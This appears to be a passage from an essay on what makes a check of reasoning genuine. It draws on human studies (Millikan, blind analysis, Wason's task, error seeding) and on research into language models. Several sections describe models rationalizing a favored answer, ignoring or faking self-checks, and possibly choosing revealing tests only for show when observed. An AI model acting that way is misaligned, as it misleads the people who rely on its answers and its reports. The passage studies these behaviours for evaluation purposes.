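While writing arguments, participants were no better than chance at telling their valid answers from their invalid ones. They did noticeably better when they thought the arguments were someone else's. The first experiment, with 237 people, gave similar results. Those who didn't notice the switch rejected 66 percent of their own arguments for invalid answers and 41 percent of those for valid ones.

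The overall rejection rate overstates how critical the participants were. To "reject" the disguised argument, they only had to keep the answer they believed was theirs, so a stubborn person who never read the argument would also count as rejecting it. The difference between 69 and 43 percent is better evidence of real checking. But people whose real answer was invalid were told they had given the valid one, and some may simply have recognized it as correct.

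Leaving out the people who noticed the switch also affects the result. In the second experiment, 61 percent of those with a valid answer noticed, compared with 30 percent of those with an invalid one. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* suggests that some of the remaining participants paid little attention to the problems or their own answers.

The switch made participants think both that someone else had written the argument and that it contradicted their own answer. Trouche and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to compare producing an argument with evaluating an opponent's, but the design can't show how much of the effect came from authorship. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe an experiment that changed only the source. People received equally strong arguments from sources they greatly trusted or distrusted, and the source did not seem to affect their evaluations.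 This suggests that disagreement caused much of the effect in Trouche and colleagues' study, although distrusting an author is different from being the author. Neither experiment gave people much reason to want a particular conclusion to be true.

### Measurements after Millikan

The best-known example of unequal scrutiny in science comes from the physicist Richard Feynman's speech *Cargo Cult Science* (1974). Robert Millikan had measured the charge of the electron by observing tiny oil drops. He got 1.592 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, according to the American Physical Society's article *August, 1913*. The modern value is 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹, and his result differed probably because he used the wrong figure for the viscosity of air.

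Feynman said that later measurements rose gradually until they settled at the right value. He thought this happened because physicists looked for a reason their result might be wrong when it was well above Millikan's, but looked less hard when it was close to Millikan's.

The published measurements don't show this slow climb. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) lists the measurements its author could find. An X-ray measurement from 1928 gave 1.5924, almost the same as Millikan's value. Another gave 1.5988 in 1929, and a third gave 1.6031 in 1931, already slightly above the modern value. Two results published in 1936, in papers on oil drops and the viscosity of air, were 1.5850 and 1.6071. According to SciPython, only two results from other methods seem tied to Millikan's, and the error range of one of them includes the modern value.

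DavePhD, a contributor to the forum Skeptics Stack Exchange, rejects Feynman's story and quotes a 1935 review article. In 1929, physicists generally accepted Millikan's value as accurate to within 1 part in 1,000. By 1935 they had two rival values, Millikan's and one from X-rays, which differed by more than 7 parts in 1,000. This was an open disagreement between two methods, which is not what Feynman described.

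Feynman could still be right about some of the experimenters. The 1928 result was below the modern value by about four times its stated uncertainty, and very close to what its author would have expected. But published values can't show how hard anyone looked for mistakes.

Millikan's own notebooks provide better evidence. Jeng reports in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* that Millikan claimed to have published every drop he had studied over 60 consecutive days, but had left some out, often after calculating their charge. In many cases the equipment had failed or the data were inconsistent, but he discarded a few drops only because their charge was too far from the value he believed in.

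Jeng also describes early measurements of the electron's g-factor, a magnetic property whose correct value is about 2. In 1915, Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas expected a value of 1 and measured 1.02. The American physicist Barnett had independently obtained 2.0 and 2.3, but after hearing about their result he repeated his experiments and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4. The historian Peter Galison suspects that Einstein and de Haas corrected problems that made their value too high and left alone problems that made it too low.

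The largest sample that Jeng cites comes from psychology. In 1978, Robert Rosenthal reviewed 21 studies in which observers' records could be compared with a machine's, covering about 140,000 observations by more than 300 people. About two-thirds of the recording errors favored the observer's hypothesis. If observers initially made equal numbers of errors in each direction, they left twice as many favorable ones uncorrected. They may also have made more favorable errors initially, in which case the bias was partly in the observing.

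### Blind analysis

Blind analysis aims to prevent unequal scrutiny by hiding the result from the people checking it. In a 2015 *Nature* essay, summarized by Stanford News (2015), the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called for more sciences to use it. A computer alters the data, and the researchers learn the real result only when their analysis is almost complete. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* recommends the method for experimental psychology, with one person altering the data and another planning the analysis.

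Suppose a physicist hopes to find a charge of 0.33. A computer adds a secret number, say 0.41, to every measurement, so a charge of 0.25 appears as 0.66. The physicist then looks for faults in the equipment and the calculations as usual, but can't tell which corrections would bring the result closer to 0.33. Once the analysis is final, the computer reveals the secret number. The physicist subtracts it and has to accept 0.25.

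William Fairbank's research group used blind analysis in its search for free quarks, particles whose charge is one or two thirds of the electron's. The group had measured charges of -0.343, 0.001 and 0.328 on small metal spheres, in units of the electron's charge. These fit the theory very well, but other laboratories could not find free quarks. According to UBC's lecture slides *Blind Analyses*, the physicist Luis Alvarez suggested adding unknown random numbers to the data. With this blinding, the group got charges of 0.189 and 0.253, which don't fit the theory. Jeng writes that the group reanalyzed its original data, while the slides refer to a new set. If the data were new, blinding may not explain the whole difference.

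Blinding a checker makes it treat all answers alike, but doesn't ensure that it checks them well. If the partisan checker couldn't tell which answers were welcome, it would apply one standard to all of them. With its current standard for unwelcome answers, it would catch 18 of the 20 errors and reject 8 of the 80 right answers. With its standard for welcome answers, it would approve all 100, including the 20 errors.

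A reasoner can't easily blind itself to an answer it has just given. Someone else can help by removing the answer before the check, or by showing it next to a rival answer without saying which one the reasoner chose. But blinding also removes information that a checker could use. A calculation that gives a probability of 1.3 must contain a mistake, and nobody should ignore that just to treat all answers alike.

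### When unequal scrutiny is reasonable

Results that conflict with well-founded beliefs are more often mistaken than results that agree with them. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), argued that people can therefore reasonably look harder at evidence against their beliefs. Scientists similarly spend more time on anomalies than on results that fit.

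Another reason to check unwelcome answers more closely is Dorst's argument that finding no flaw is more ambiguous evidence than finding one. Someone with time to examine only one of two studies should therefore choose the one where they are more likely to find a flaw, which will usually be the study that contradicts what they believe.

Both arguments depend on the expectation being accurate. Suppose a solver answers 100 yes-or-no questions and is right 80 percent of the time, whichever answer is correct. The checker expects most of the correct answers to be "yes".

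| Questions whose correct answer is "yes" | "Yes" answers given | Of these, wrong | "No" answers given | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 74 | 2 | 26 | 18 |
| 50 of 100 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 10 |

If "yes" is correct for 90 of the questions, the expectation is sound, because only 3 percent of the "yes" answers are wrong, compared with 69 percent of the "no" answers. Suppose a checker has the careful checker's detection and false-alarm rates, repairs perfectly, and examines only the "no" answers. On average it corrects 14.4 of them and spoils 0.4. Examining the "yes" answers as well would correct 1.6 and spoil 3.6, so the final score is better if the checker skips them.

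If "yes" is correct for only half of the questions, the same policy catches 8 of the 10 wrong "no" answers and none of the 10 wrong "yes" answers. This is almost exactly the partisan checker's record, and it arises because the checker's expectation is now wrong. People who expect "yes" only because they want it to be true can easily believe that their expectation is accurate when it is wrong.

Even when its expectation is accurate, the checker has not tested the "yes" answers it left alone. They warrant 97 percent confidence only because of the solver's record and how common "yes" is.

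The consequences of a mistake can also justify unequal scrutiny, and sometimes they are a reason to examine the welcome answer more closely. An engineer hopes to find that a bridge will hold, but people could die if that finding is wrong. The engineer should check it harder than a finding that the bridge needs more steel.

The criterion should therefore apply only when two answers are equally likely to be wrong and mistakes in them would be equally serious. A checker should then be equally likely to catch an error in either. The partisan checker still fails, because a fifth of its welcome answers and a fifth of its unwelcome ones are wrong, and nothing in the example makes one kind of error worse.

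Descriptions of motivated skepticism often combine preference with expectation. LessWrong's *Motivated skepticism* defines it as being more skeptical of claims that one dislikes "or intuitively disbelieve[s]". Disliking a claim is no reason to think it false, but disbelieving it can be a good reason to check it. Edwards and Smith (1996) call it widely accepted that prior beliefs affect how closely people examine information, but this alone doesn't show that people are treating the evidence unfairly. The physicists who deferred to Millikan or Einstein may also have been following an expectation that was reasonable at the time but wrong.

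To separate the two influences, an experimenter has to change what the checker wants while keeping the probability of error the same. For example, the experimenter could give two groups the same results with the same planted errors, and pay one group to find that the results are right and the other to find that they are wrong.

### The same error in a different place

Experiments on language models can control the error precisely, because a researcher can put the same text anywhere. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed errors either in a user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In the simplest example, the inserted text gives the answer to 1 + 1 as 3. A model explained that the answer is 2 when this text was in the user's message, but when it was in the model's own reply, the model stopped after the inserted text without correcting it.

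Tsui measured the difference as a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80 percent of the time when the error is in the user's message and 40 percent of the time when it is in its own reply, its blind spot is 50 percent. The benchmark has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with errors written by another model, and 448 problems with errors that language models made while trying to solve them.

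The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open models that don't write long reasoning traces before answering. It was 52.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Each comparison uses the same error, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference.

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B rose from 4.5 to 79.3 percent accuracy, close to its 89.4 percent with reasoning on. So the models mostly failed to start a check, rather than carrying one out badly. A detection rate based only on the checks they wrote would miss this problem. But every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

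Tsui attributes the blind spot mainly to training data. Common datasets for non-reasoning models contain almost no examples of a writer noticing and fixing a mistake. Training one small model on 5,306 reasoning traces, which often include such corrections, reduced its blind spot by 76 percent. The headline figure is a poor guide to models trained to reason, because their blind spots were small or even negative. When the blind spot was negative, they corrected errors in their own replies slightly more often than errors in a user's message.

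None of this involves a preference for one answer over another, since the models had no reason to favor 3 as the answer to 1 + 1. Tsui describes the result as an effect of conversational role rather than authorship, because the model did not write the inserted errors. Moving an error from the user's message to the model's reply also changes its position in the conversation, and the experiment can't separate the effect of role from the effect of position.

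The effect was much smaller for errors that models had made themselves and failed to correct. When Tsui put these in a user's message, the models caught between 4.3 and 10.8 percent of them, which shows that they could have caught at least that share. They may have been unable to recognize the rest wherever they appeared. The result also bears on the wider dispute about whether tests with planted mistakes can measure the power to find natural ones.

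### Belief and bias in models

A model's initial beliefs also affect its reasoning. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured the probability each model assigned to each answer without reasoning, then had it reason before answering. Their most detailed analysis was of Mistral-7B on common-sense questions. When that model began with a strong belief, it wrote shorter reasoning that was more likely to support the belief, and it gave fewer reasons for rejecting the other options.

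Reasoning only briefly about a confident answer can be sensible if the confidence is accurate. But Mistral-7B also tended to keep its answer when it was confidently wrong, and its accuracy on these questions fell slightly with reasoning, from 71.1 to 69.0 percent. This is poor scrutiny of an answer the model believed, but Wan and colleagues did not test whether a model scrutinizes an answer less when it is rewarded for that answer.

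Arcuschin and colleagues came closer to testing for a favored answer by using reversed questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Both questions depend on the same facts, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain why a model gets one right and the other wrong. The researchers wrote 4,834 of these pairs on subjects such as geography and films, and 15 models answered each question ten times.

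They counted a pair as evidence of rationalization only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to all the questions of that type leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 percent.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against this lean.

GPT-4o-mini met all three conditions on 13.49 percent of pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42 percent. The rate was 0.37 percent for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04 percent (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short period of reasoning. When the researchers collected more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, about 76 percent of these pairs still met the conditions.

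In one pair, the models had to compare the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered "no". Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and wrongly answered "no". It answered "no" 198 times out of 200 to the first question and 126 out of 200 to the second. In other cases, a model gave the same film different release dates, so both questions got the same answer.

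This is a clear double standard, because the model accepted an argument from hemispheres when it led to "no" and dismissed it when it would have led to "yes". But a tendency to say "no" to one kind of question isn't necessarily a wish for that answer. Arcuschin and colleagues also consider a simpler explanation, that reversing a question changes which facts the model recalls. They think rationalization fits better, partly because they could detect some of the bias in the model's internal activity before the model began to reason. Their percentages are not detection rates for self-checks, because they were studying how models build arguments.

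In 2026, Mirtaheri and Belkin compared the remark about an expert's opinion with two other ways of suggesting an answer to small models. One was a label in the prompt marking an option as correct. The other made it look as if the model had already given the answer, then asked it to explain its reasoning. This last method was the most effective of the three, which fits Tsui's finding that models examine text less critically when it appears in their own reply.

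Their measurements of internal activity can also show that a model favors an answer before it starts to justify it. A classifier that read this activity before the model had written a word predicted whether the model would switch to the suggested answer about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading the whole trace. Another classifier could identify the suggested option at the start of a trace, was near chance in the middle, and improved again towards the end. So the suggestion seems to matter again as the model settles on its answer, even if the trace never mentions it.

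Mirtaheri and Belkin call the switched answers "motivated", but the word describes how the answers changed and does not imply that the models wanted anything. An expert's opinion is also evidence, so following it can be reasonable. A direct test of preference would reward a model for confirming one answer in half the trials and its rival in the other half, with the same error planted in both. The difference between the two detection rates would measure how much the reward affected the check.

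## The view that a real check is an honest attempt to find out

On the fifth view, a check is real only if the checker is trying to find out whether an answer is right. A checker can treat all answers alike without caring whether any of them is right, as the empty checker does. Melchior requires a person to use a method with the intention of determining whether a claim is true, which is a mild version of this view. Stronger versions make the checker's motive the main difference between a real check and a pretense.

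### Sham and fake reasoning

In about 1896, the American philosopher C. S. Peirce described people who say that reason guides their conduct, but who look ahead to see where a method of reasoning will lead before they accept it. Their conclusion determines their reasoning, when it should be the other way round. Peirce called this pretense "sham reasoning" and predicted that if it became common, people would come to see reasoning as "mainly decorative" (quoted in Haack 1995). Zhao and colleagues happen to use the same word, "decorative", for steps with almost no influence on a model's answer.

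In *Serious Philosophy* (Haack, 2016), Susan Haack, a philosopher who draws heavily on Peirce, contrasts the genuine inquirer with two kinds of pretender. The genuine inquirer wants the true answer, whatever it turns out to be. The sham reasoner looks for reasons to support a conclusion that no evidence could make them give up. The fake reasoner also defends a conclusion chosen in advance, but doesn't care whether it is true and does so for personal gain, perhaps fame or the approval of colleagues.

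Either the fake reasoner or the sham reasoner could have the partisan checker's record. Someone could tell them apart by changing which conclusion benefits the reasoner. The fake reasoner would switch to the conclusion that now benefits them, while the sham reasoner would stay with the old one.

A genuine inquirer can have selfish reasons for wanting the truth. Haack (2004), in *The Ideal of Intellectual Integrity, in Life and Literature*, counts people who want to cure their own child or get rich as genuine inquirers, as long as only the true answer will do. Her main example is Ernest Pontifex, the young clergyman in Samuel Butler's novel *The Way of All Flesh*. Ernest tries to convert a tinker, who asks him to tell the story of the Resurrection as St. John's Gospel gives it. Ernest muddles the four Gospels together, and the tinker sends him away to get them straight. Ernest then tries,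 for the first time, to find out *whether* the accounts are accurate instead of to show *that* they are.

The fake reasoner closely resembles the bullshitter in Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* (1986). A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, but Frankfurt's bullshitter ignores it. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, call this indifference to truth and falsity "alethic indifference". In one of Frankfurt's examples, Fania Pascal has just had her tonsils out and tells the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein that she feels like a dog that has been run over. He is disgusted, and replies that she doesn't know how such a dog feels. Frankfurt interprets Wittgenstein as complaining that she is "not even trying" to describe her feeling accurately. The same complaint applies to a checker that writes "let me check" and checks nothing.

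Frankfurt also compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing and is wrong only in how it was made. The two identical traces about 397 fit this comparison well. But how a trace was made includes the method as well as the motive, so someone who thinks severity is what matters can also accept the comparison.

### Why motive seems to matter

Suppose an accountant knows an excellent test for false invoices but uses it only on suppliers that the firm wants to drop. A trainee checks every invoice, but only for spelling mistakes, a test that catches very few false ones. Most people would blame the accountant but would just teach the trainee a better test. The difference is practical as well as moral, because a better test would help the trainee but not the accountant, who already has one.

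Haack argues in *Serious Philosophy* that a serious inquirer needs both honesty and persistence. She puts honesty first because hard work makes a dishonest person's pretense more convincing, while an honest person who doesn't work hard just achieves less.

In the earlier example of 100 measurements, more effort would make the partisan checker's result worse. It missed only one of the low measurements, and the average came out 0.09 units too high. If it had caught that one too, the average would have been 0.10 units too high. If the weak checker doubled its detection rate to 40 percent with more effort, it would leave six errors on each side instead of eight, and the average would still be correct.

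Motive also helps predict what a checker will do if its detection rate drops because the solver has started making different errors. A checker who wants the truth has a reason to notice the drop and look for another test, while one who only wants approval has a reason only if someone else is likely to notice.

### Honest people and useless checks

A sincere attempt to find out isn't always a real check. According to an old folk belief, a silver spoon turns black in a pot of poisonous mushrooms. A cook who tries this may care deeply about the answer, but the poison in a death cap doesn't blacken silver, so the test can't detect it.

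Bad motives don't rule out a good check either. Haack accepts that sham reasoners sometimes defend true conclusions, and points out that when two of them defend contradictory claims, one must be right. Their opposition can also be useful. Suppose a second partisan checker has the opposite preferences to the first, and an answer passes only if both approve it. Together they reject 18 of the 20 wrong answers and 8 of the 80 right ones. Of the 74 answers that pass, 72 are right, or 97 percent, compared with 95 percent for the careful checker. Neither partisan is trying to find the truth, but the procedure is an excellent test, provided their preferences are opposed. Courts use a similar arrangement when they give each side its own lawyer.

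Motives are also hard to see, even for the person who has them. Haack's pseudo-inquirer deceives themselves as well as other people. Nobody can simply decide to believe something, so a person who wants to reach a particular conclusion has to pay attention to the favorable evidence, avoid the rest, and not notice that they are doing so. If they succeed, they will sincerely report that they are trying to find out the truth. Batista (2020), in *On Bullshit*, quotes Frankfurt's denial that the truth about oneself is the easiest truth to know. A checker's own assurance of honesty is therefore weak evidence that the check is honest.

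People can rationalize without strongly wanting a particular answer. The participants in the experiments by Trouche and colleagues had little reason to prefer one solution to a logic problem, but while writing arguments for their own answers, they could not tell valid ones from invalid ones. A criterion based only on dishonest motives would miss this kind of rationalization.

Haack also says that motives are usually mixed and that both honesty and persistence come in degrees. A scientist may want both the truth and a promotion. It is hard to say how much the scientist must want the truth for their checks to be real, but the share of errors those checks catch can be measured.

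### Trying without settling the question of intentions

With language models, there is the further question of whether they have motives at all. One way to avoid it is to define trying as the use of one's abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a tendency to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it like this:

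goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. The researchers separately tested how accurately the model could estimate the height of a single block, and used the results to simulate the tower it would build if it made full use of that ability. Suppose random choices give a tower of 15 centimeters on average, full use of the model's ability gives 17, and the model's actual towers average 16. Then its goal-directedness is 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 by doing as well as its poor measurements allow.

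Most of the eight models that Everitt and colleagues tested fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the method separates a lack of ability from a failure to use it, which a detection rate combines. A checker that catches 20 percent of errors is trying in this sense if it can do no better, but not if it could catch 80 percent. The models that Tsui studied had unused ability, since adding "Wait" often made them correct errors they had passed over.

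The method depends on measuring ability fairly. If a model also holds back in the separate test, it will wrongly look weak. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the reverse problem, that repeated failure may come from a lack of ability rather than the lack of a goal. An agent that walks into a wall, for example, may be pursuing its goal with a wrong map. The researchers therefore also used probes to decode an agent's plans and its picture of its surroundings from its internal activity, and compared its actions with what they decoded.

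High effort is still not enough, because a partisan may work very hard to confirm an answer. The effort has to be directed at finding out whether the answer is right. Three kinds of behavior would be evidence of this:

- The checker picks the more revealing of two available tests.
- It continues until the question is settled, not until support appears.
- It acts on bad news.

### Picking the more revealing test

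In a 1960 study, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a hidden rule, which they tried to discover by proposing other sets of three. The rule was that the numbers increase. Someone who suspects "numbers that go up by two" and proposes 8-10-12 will hear "yes" and keep the wrong guess. If they propose 1-2-3, which breaks the suspected rule, they will also hear "yes" and learn that the guess is wrong. People whose first announced rule was correct had proposed 1.79 sets that broke their current guess for every set that fitted it. For those whose first announced rule was wrong, the ratio was 0.24.

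Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, repeated the experiment with various hidden rules and eleven language models, counting a model with its reasoning mode on and off as two. Without special prompts, the models discovered between 6 and 73 percent of the rules within 45 turns. Nine of the eleven proposed at least twice as many sets that fitted their guess as sets that broke it, and models with a higher share of guess-breaking sets tended to succeed more often. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) similarly reports that a high share of confirming tests strongly predicted failure in another set of rule-discovery games.

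Two prompts designed for people improved the results. With one, the model had to construct a set that was opposite to the last one in some respect, and with the other, it had to look for two complementary rules at once. Jhaveri and colleagues report that average success rose from 42 to 56 percent, but the scores for individual models show that these figures cover only the six models with reasoning on. For the other five, average success was 19 percent without a special prompt, 25 percent with the first prompt and 13 percent with the second. Where a prompt helped, the model must have had some ability it wasn't using, although the prompt also supplied a strategy.

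The ratio is only a rough guide to honest effort. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-32B raised its success from 33 to 41 percent but lowered its ratio from 0.50 to 0.14. A test that fits the current guess can also refute it. If someone suspects "increasing numbers" and the hidden rule is "increasing even numbers", proposing 1-2-3 fits the guess but gets a "no", which shows the guess is wrong. An honest checker should therefore pick the test whose result depends most on whether the answer is right, whether or not the test looks like an attempt to refute it.

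This habit may carry over to self-checks. When Jhaveri and colleagues trained models on the behavior the prompts had produced, the models also became better at correcting their own wrong solutions in mathematics. That improvement doesn't show how often they abandoned correct solutions.

### Stopping and acting on bad news

Suppose a checker keeps testing an answer until it is 95 percent confident that the answer is either right or wrong. If it starts out 80 percent confident that the answer is right and updates correctly, it will accept about 83 percent of answers and reject about 17 percent, because its average confidence must stay at 80 percent. A checker that stops only when it finds support can reach 95 percent confidence on at most 84 percent of answers (0.80 / 0.95). The two can therefore accept almost the same share of answers, but the first rejects the rest, while the second goes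 on testing them until it runs out of time and may then keep them anyway. A checker's honesty therefore shows mainly in how it handles checks that fail to produce support.

Haack gives two examples of scientists and mathematicians acting on bad news. In 1902, Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege about a contradiction in Frege's system of logic. Frege replied that it had shaken the basis on which he intended to build arithmetic, and began writing an appendix to a book that was already at the printer. When Rosalind Franklin pointed out that DNA contains ten times as much water as James Watson's model had room for, Watson admitted the mistake and started again. Both men had to acknowledge a serious problem and do more work, so their responses are much better evidence of a wish to know than the words "let me check", which take no effort to write.

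A checker can also act on bad news by keeping the answer with less confidence and running another test, but carrying on exactly as before is a bad sign.

### Two checkers with the same detection rate

Ada and Ben check answers to arithmetic problems. Each can estimate the answer or recalculate it, and for each of them the two tests take the same time. Ada is a novice who makes many mistakes when she recalculates, and Ben is an expert. Both have a false-alarm rate of 5 percent with either test, and both treat welcome and unwelcome answers alike.

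| Checker | Errors caught by estimating | Errors caught by recalculating | Test chosen | Detection rate | Share of own best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 20% | 50% | Recalculating | 50% | 100% |
| Ben | 50% | 90% | Estimating | 50% | 56% |

If the solver is right 80 percent of the time, a pass from either Ada or Ben raises confidence in the answer to 88 percent. Someone who only wants to know how far to trust one approved answer therefore has no reason to prefer Ada's approval to Ben's. None of the measures in the first four criteria distinguishes the two checkers, but Ada and Ben choose their tests in opposite ways.

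The choice matters because Ada and Ben need different help. If a teacher improves Ada's recalculation until it catches 90 percent of errors, her detection rate will rise to 90 percent. The same lessons would do nothing for Ben, who can already recalculate that well but doesn't, and needs a reason to do it.

Ben's choice does not prove that he is avoiding the truth, since he may not know that recalculating is better. Laziness can't explain the choice, because the two tests take equally long. An observer could find out whether he knows by watching him check a rival's work. If he recalculates the rival's work but estimates when checking his own, he knows which test is more revealing and is choosing the other one for himself. The same experiment would work on a language model, which could choose between two checks of equal length after seeing how many errors each had caught in the past.

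Motive is therefore better evidence about the checker than about any single check. It helps predict which test the checker will use next time and whether instruction will help, but a pass is only as reliable as the test that produced it. (Whether Ada's honest but mediocre checking deserves its own category is a separate dispute.) A checker that knows it is being observed might pick the revealing test just for show. The result is still worth as much as if the checker had cared, because it ran the same test. Its motive is a reason to doubt the answers it checks when nobody is looking.

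## Whether planted mistakes measure the power to find real ones

A checker's detection rate is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of the errors it should have found. An experimenter can get around this by planting mistakes at known places and counting how many the checker rejects. The dispute is whether the checker would find natural errors, the ones a reasoner makes by itself, at the same rate.

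### How to plant a mistake

The experiment has five steps:

1. Collect solutions whose reasoning and final answers are both correct.
2. Make two copies of each. Insert one error into the first copy, note where it is, and confirm that it really makes the solution wrong. Leave the second copy untouched as a control.
3. Give the checker all the copies in random order, with its usual instructions and no hint that anyone has altered them.
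4. Record whether it rejects each copy and which step it objects to.
5. Work out the detection rate from the altered copies and the false-alarm rate from the controls.

Suppose a checker rejects 80 of 100 altered copies and 5 of 100 controls. Its detection rate is 80 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 71 to 87 percent), and its false-alarm rate is 5 percent (2 to 11 percent). These are the careful checker's rates, so if the solver is right 80 percent of the time, a pass again raises confidence to 0.95. The least favorable ends of both intervals give 0.92, and the most favorable give 0.97.

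Step 4 matters because a checker can reject an altered copy by luck, objecting to a correct step without detecting the planted mistake.

When a language model checks its own work, the experimenter usually cuts off the trace just after the planted error and has the model continue from there. The later steps would still use the original number, so leaving them in would give the model a second clue to the error.

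### Estimating how many bugs remain

Software engineers have used planted errors since the 1970s, when Harlan Mills of IBM proposed "error seeding" to estimate how many bugs a program still contains. Someone adds bugs to the program, and testers who don't know where they are look for bugs of any kind. The estimate is:

natural bugs in total = natural bugs found × (bugs planted / planted bugs found)

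If the testers find 7 of 10 planted bugs and 14 natural ones, the program had about 14 × 10/7 = 20 natural bugs, and 6 remain.

This assumes that planted and natural bugs are equally easy to find. If the testers find natural bugs only half as often as planted ones, their detection rate for natural bugs is 35 percent, not 70. The 14 natural bugs they found would then be out of a total of about 40, leaving about 26 in the program. The method underestimates the number of remaining bugs whenever natural bugs are harder to find than planted ones.

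Ten planted bugs are also a small sample. Finding 7 of them is compatible with a true detection rate from about 40 to 89 percent, which puts the total between 16 and 35. Planting more bugs would narrow that range but would not correct for some bugs being harder to find than others.

### Artificial faults in software

Mutation testing plants mistakes in programs automatically. A tool makes a copy of a program with one small change, such as "less than or equal to" in place of "less than", and runs the program's tests on it. It does this for thousands of copies, called mutants, and the share that the tests catch is the mutation score. Some changes have no effect on what the program does, so no test could catch them, and counting them as misses makes the score too low.

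Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared mutants with real faults made by programmers and found them about equally easy to detect. Faults that people had planted by hand were harder to detect than the real ones.

The best-known comparison, *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014), used 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five open-source programs. Sets of tests that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, even after the researchers allowed for how much of the program each set ran. For 73 percent of the real faults, the tests that exposed the fault also exposed ordinary mutants. About 17 percent had no counterpart among mutants, and many of these involved a wrong algorithm, which no small change to a correct program would produce.

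Later work weakened the case somewhat. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, pointed out that a larger set of tests catches more mutants and more real faults. When they compared sets of the same size, mutation scores correlated only weakly with the detection of real faults, although the sets with the highest scores did catch noticeably more. Mutants are therefore somewhat useful for improving tests, but a mutation score of 80 percent doesn't mean the tests would catch 80 percent of real faults.

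### Reviewers who missed inserted errors

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) inserted eight errors into a paper that the *BMJ* was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied found two errors on average, and 16 percent found none. According to *The Peer Review Process*, nobody found more than five.

Schroter and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper. On average they found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29 to 33 percent, and training made little difference.

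These rates may understate how many errors the reviewers could find, because a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws has enough reason to reject a paper and may not list seven more. The averages also leave out false alarms, so a reviewer who complained about everything would score well.

*Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* provides one rough comparison with natural flaws. It cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomized trials, which is not far below the 25 to 33 percent for inserted errors. But a reporting deficiency is missing information, and noticing an omission is a different task from noticing a mistake. To know whether the rates really agree, someone would have to give the same reviewers both planted and natural errors of the same kind.

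### Planted errors before a self-check

When Zhao and colleagues altered the numbers before a self-check, they also measured how much the model used the check. They changed each number by 3 at most and had the model answer once with the check intact and once with the check's numbers altered too. If the intact check makes the model more confident in its original answer, the model is using it. They made the same comparison with the earlier steps left correct, and averaged the sizes of the two effects:

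score = ½ × (effect of the check when earlier steps are correct + effect when they are corrupted)

Suppose a model's confidence in its answer is 0.99 with everything intact and 0.98 with only the check altered. With the earlier steps corrupted, its confidence is 0.70 if the check is intact and 0.20 if the check is altered. Altering the check therefore lowers confidence by 0.01 when the earlier steps are intact and by 0.50 when they are corrupted, and the score is the average of the two, 0.255. For a self-check, the second effect is the informative one, because a sound check of correct work should barely change the answer.

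In a forum summary of the research, Zhao, Sun and colleagues report that about 12 percent of self-check steps by a Qwen-2.5 model and 21 percent by a Nemotron model scored below 0.005, which makes those steps decorative. They also studied cases where a model had ignored a correct check and followed the corrupted steps to a wrong answer. By adjusting the model's internal activity while it read the check, they got it to the right answer in up to 51 percent of these cases, which suggests that the check contained what the model needed at least where the adjustment worked.

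This is not quite a detection rate, though, because the model wrote each check while the earlier steps were still correct, and the researchers reused that text after corrupting those steps. The experiment can show that a model ignores a good check, but not whether the model would have written a good check after making a mistake. Testing that requires having the model write a new check after the error.

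In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write one arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, for each question in MATH-500 and in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Four open models each continued reasoning freely from the error. In one trace, the error led to a conclusion of $20, but the model then gave the correct final answer, $18.

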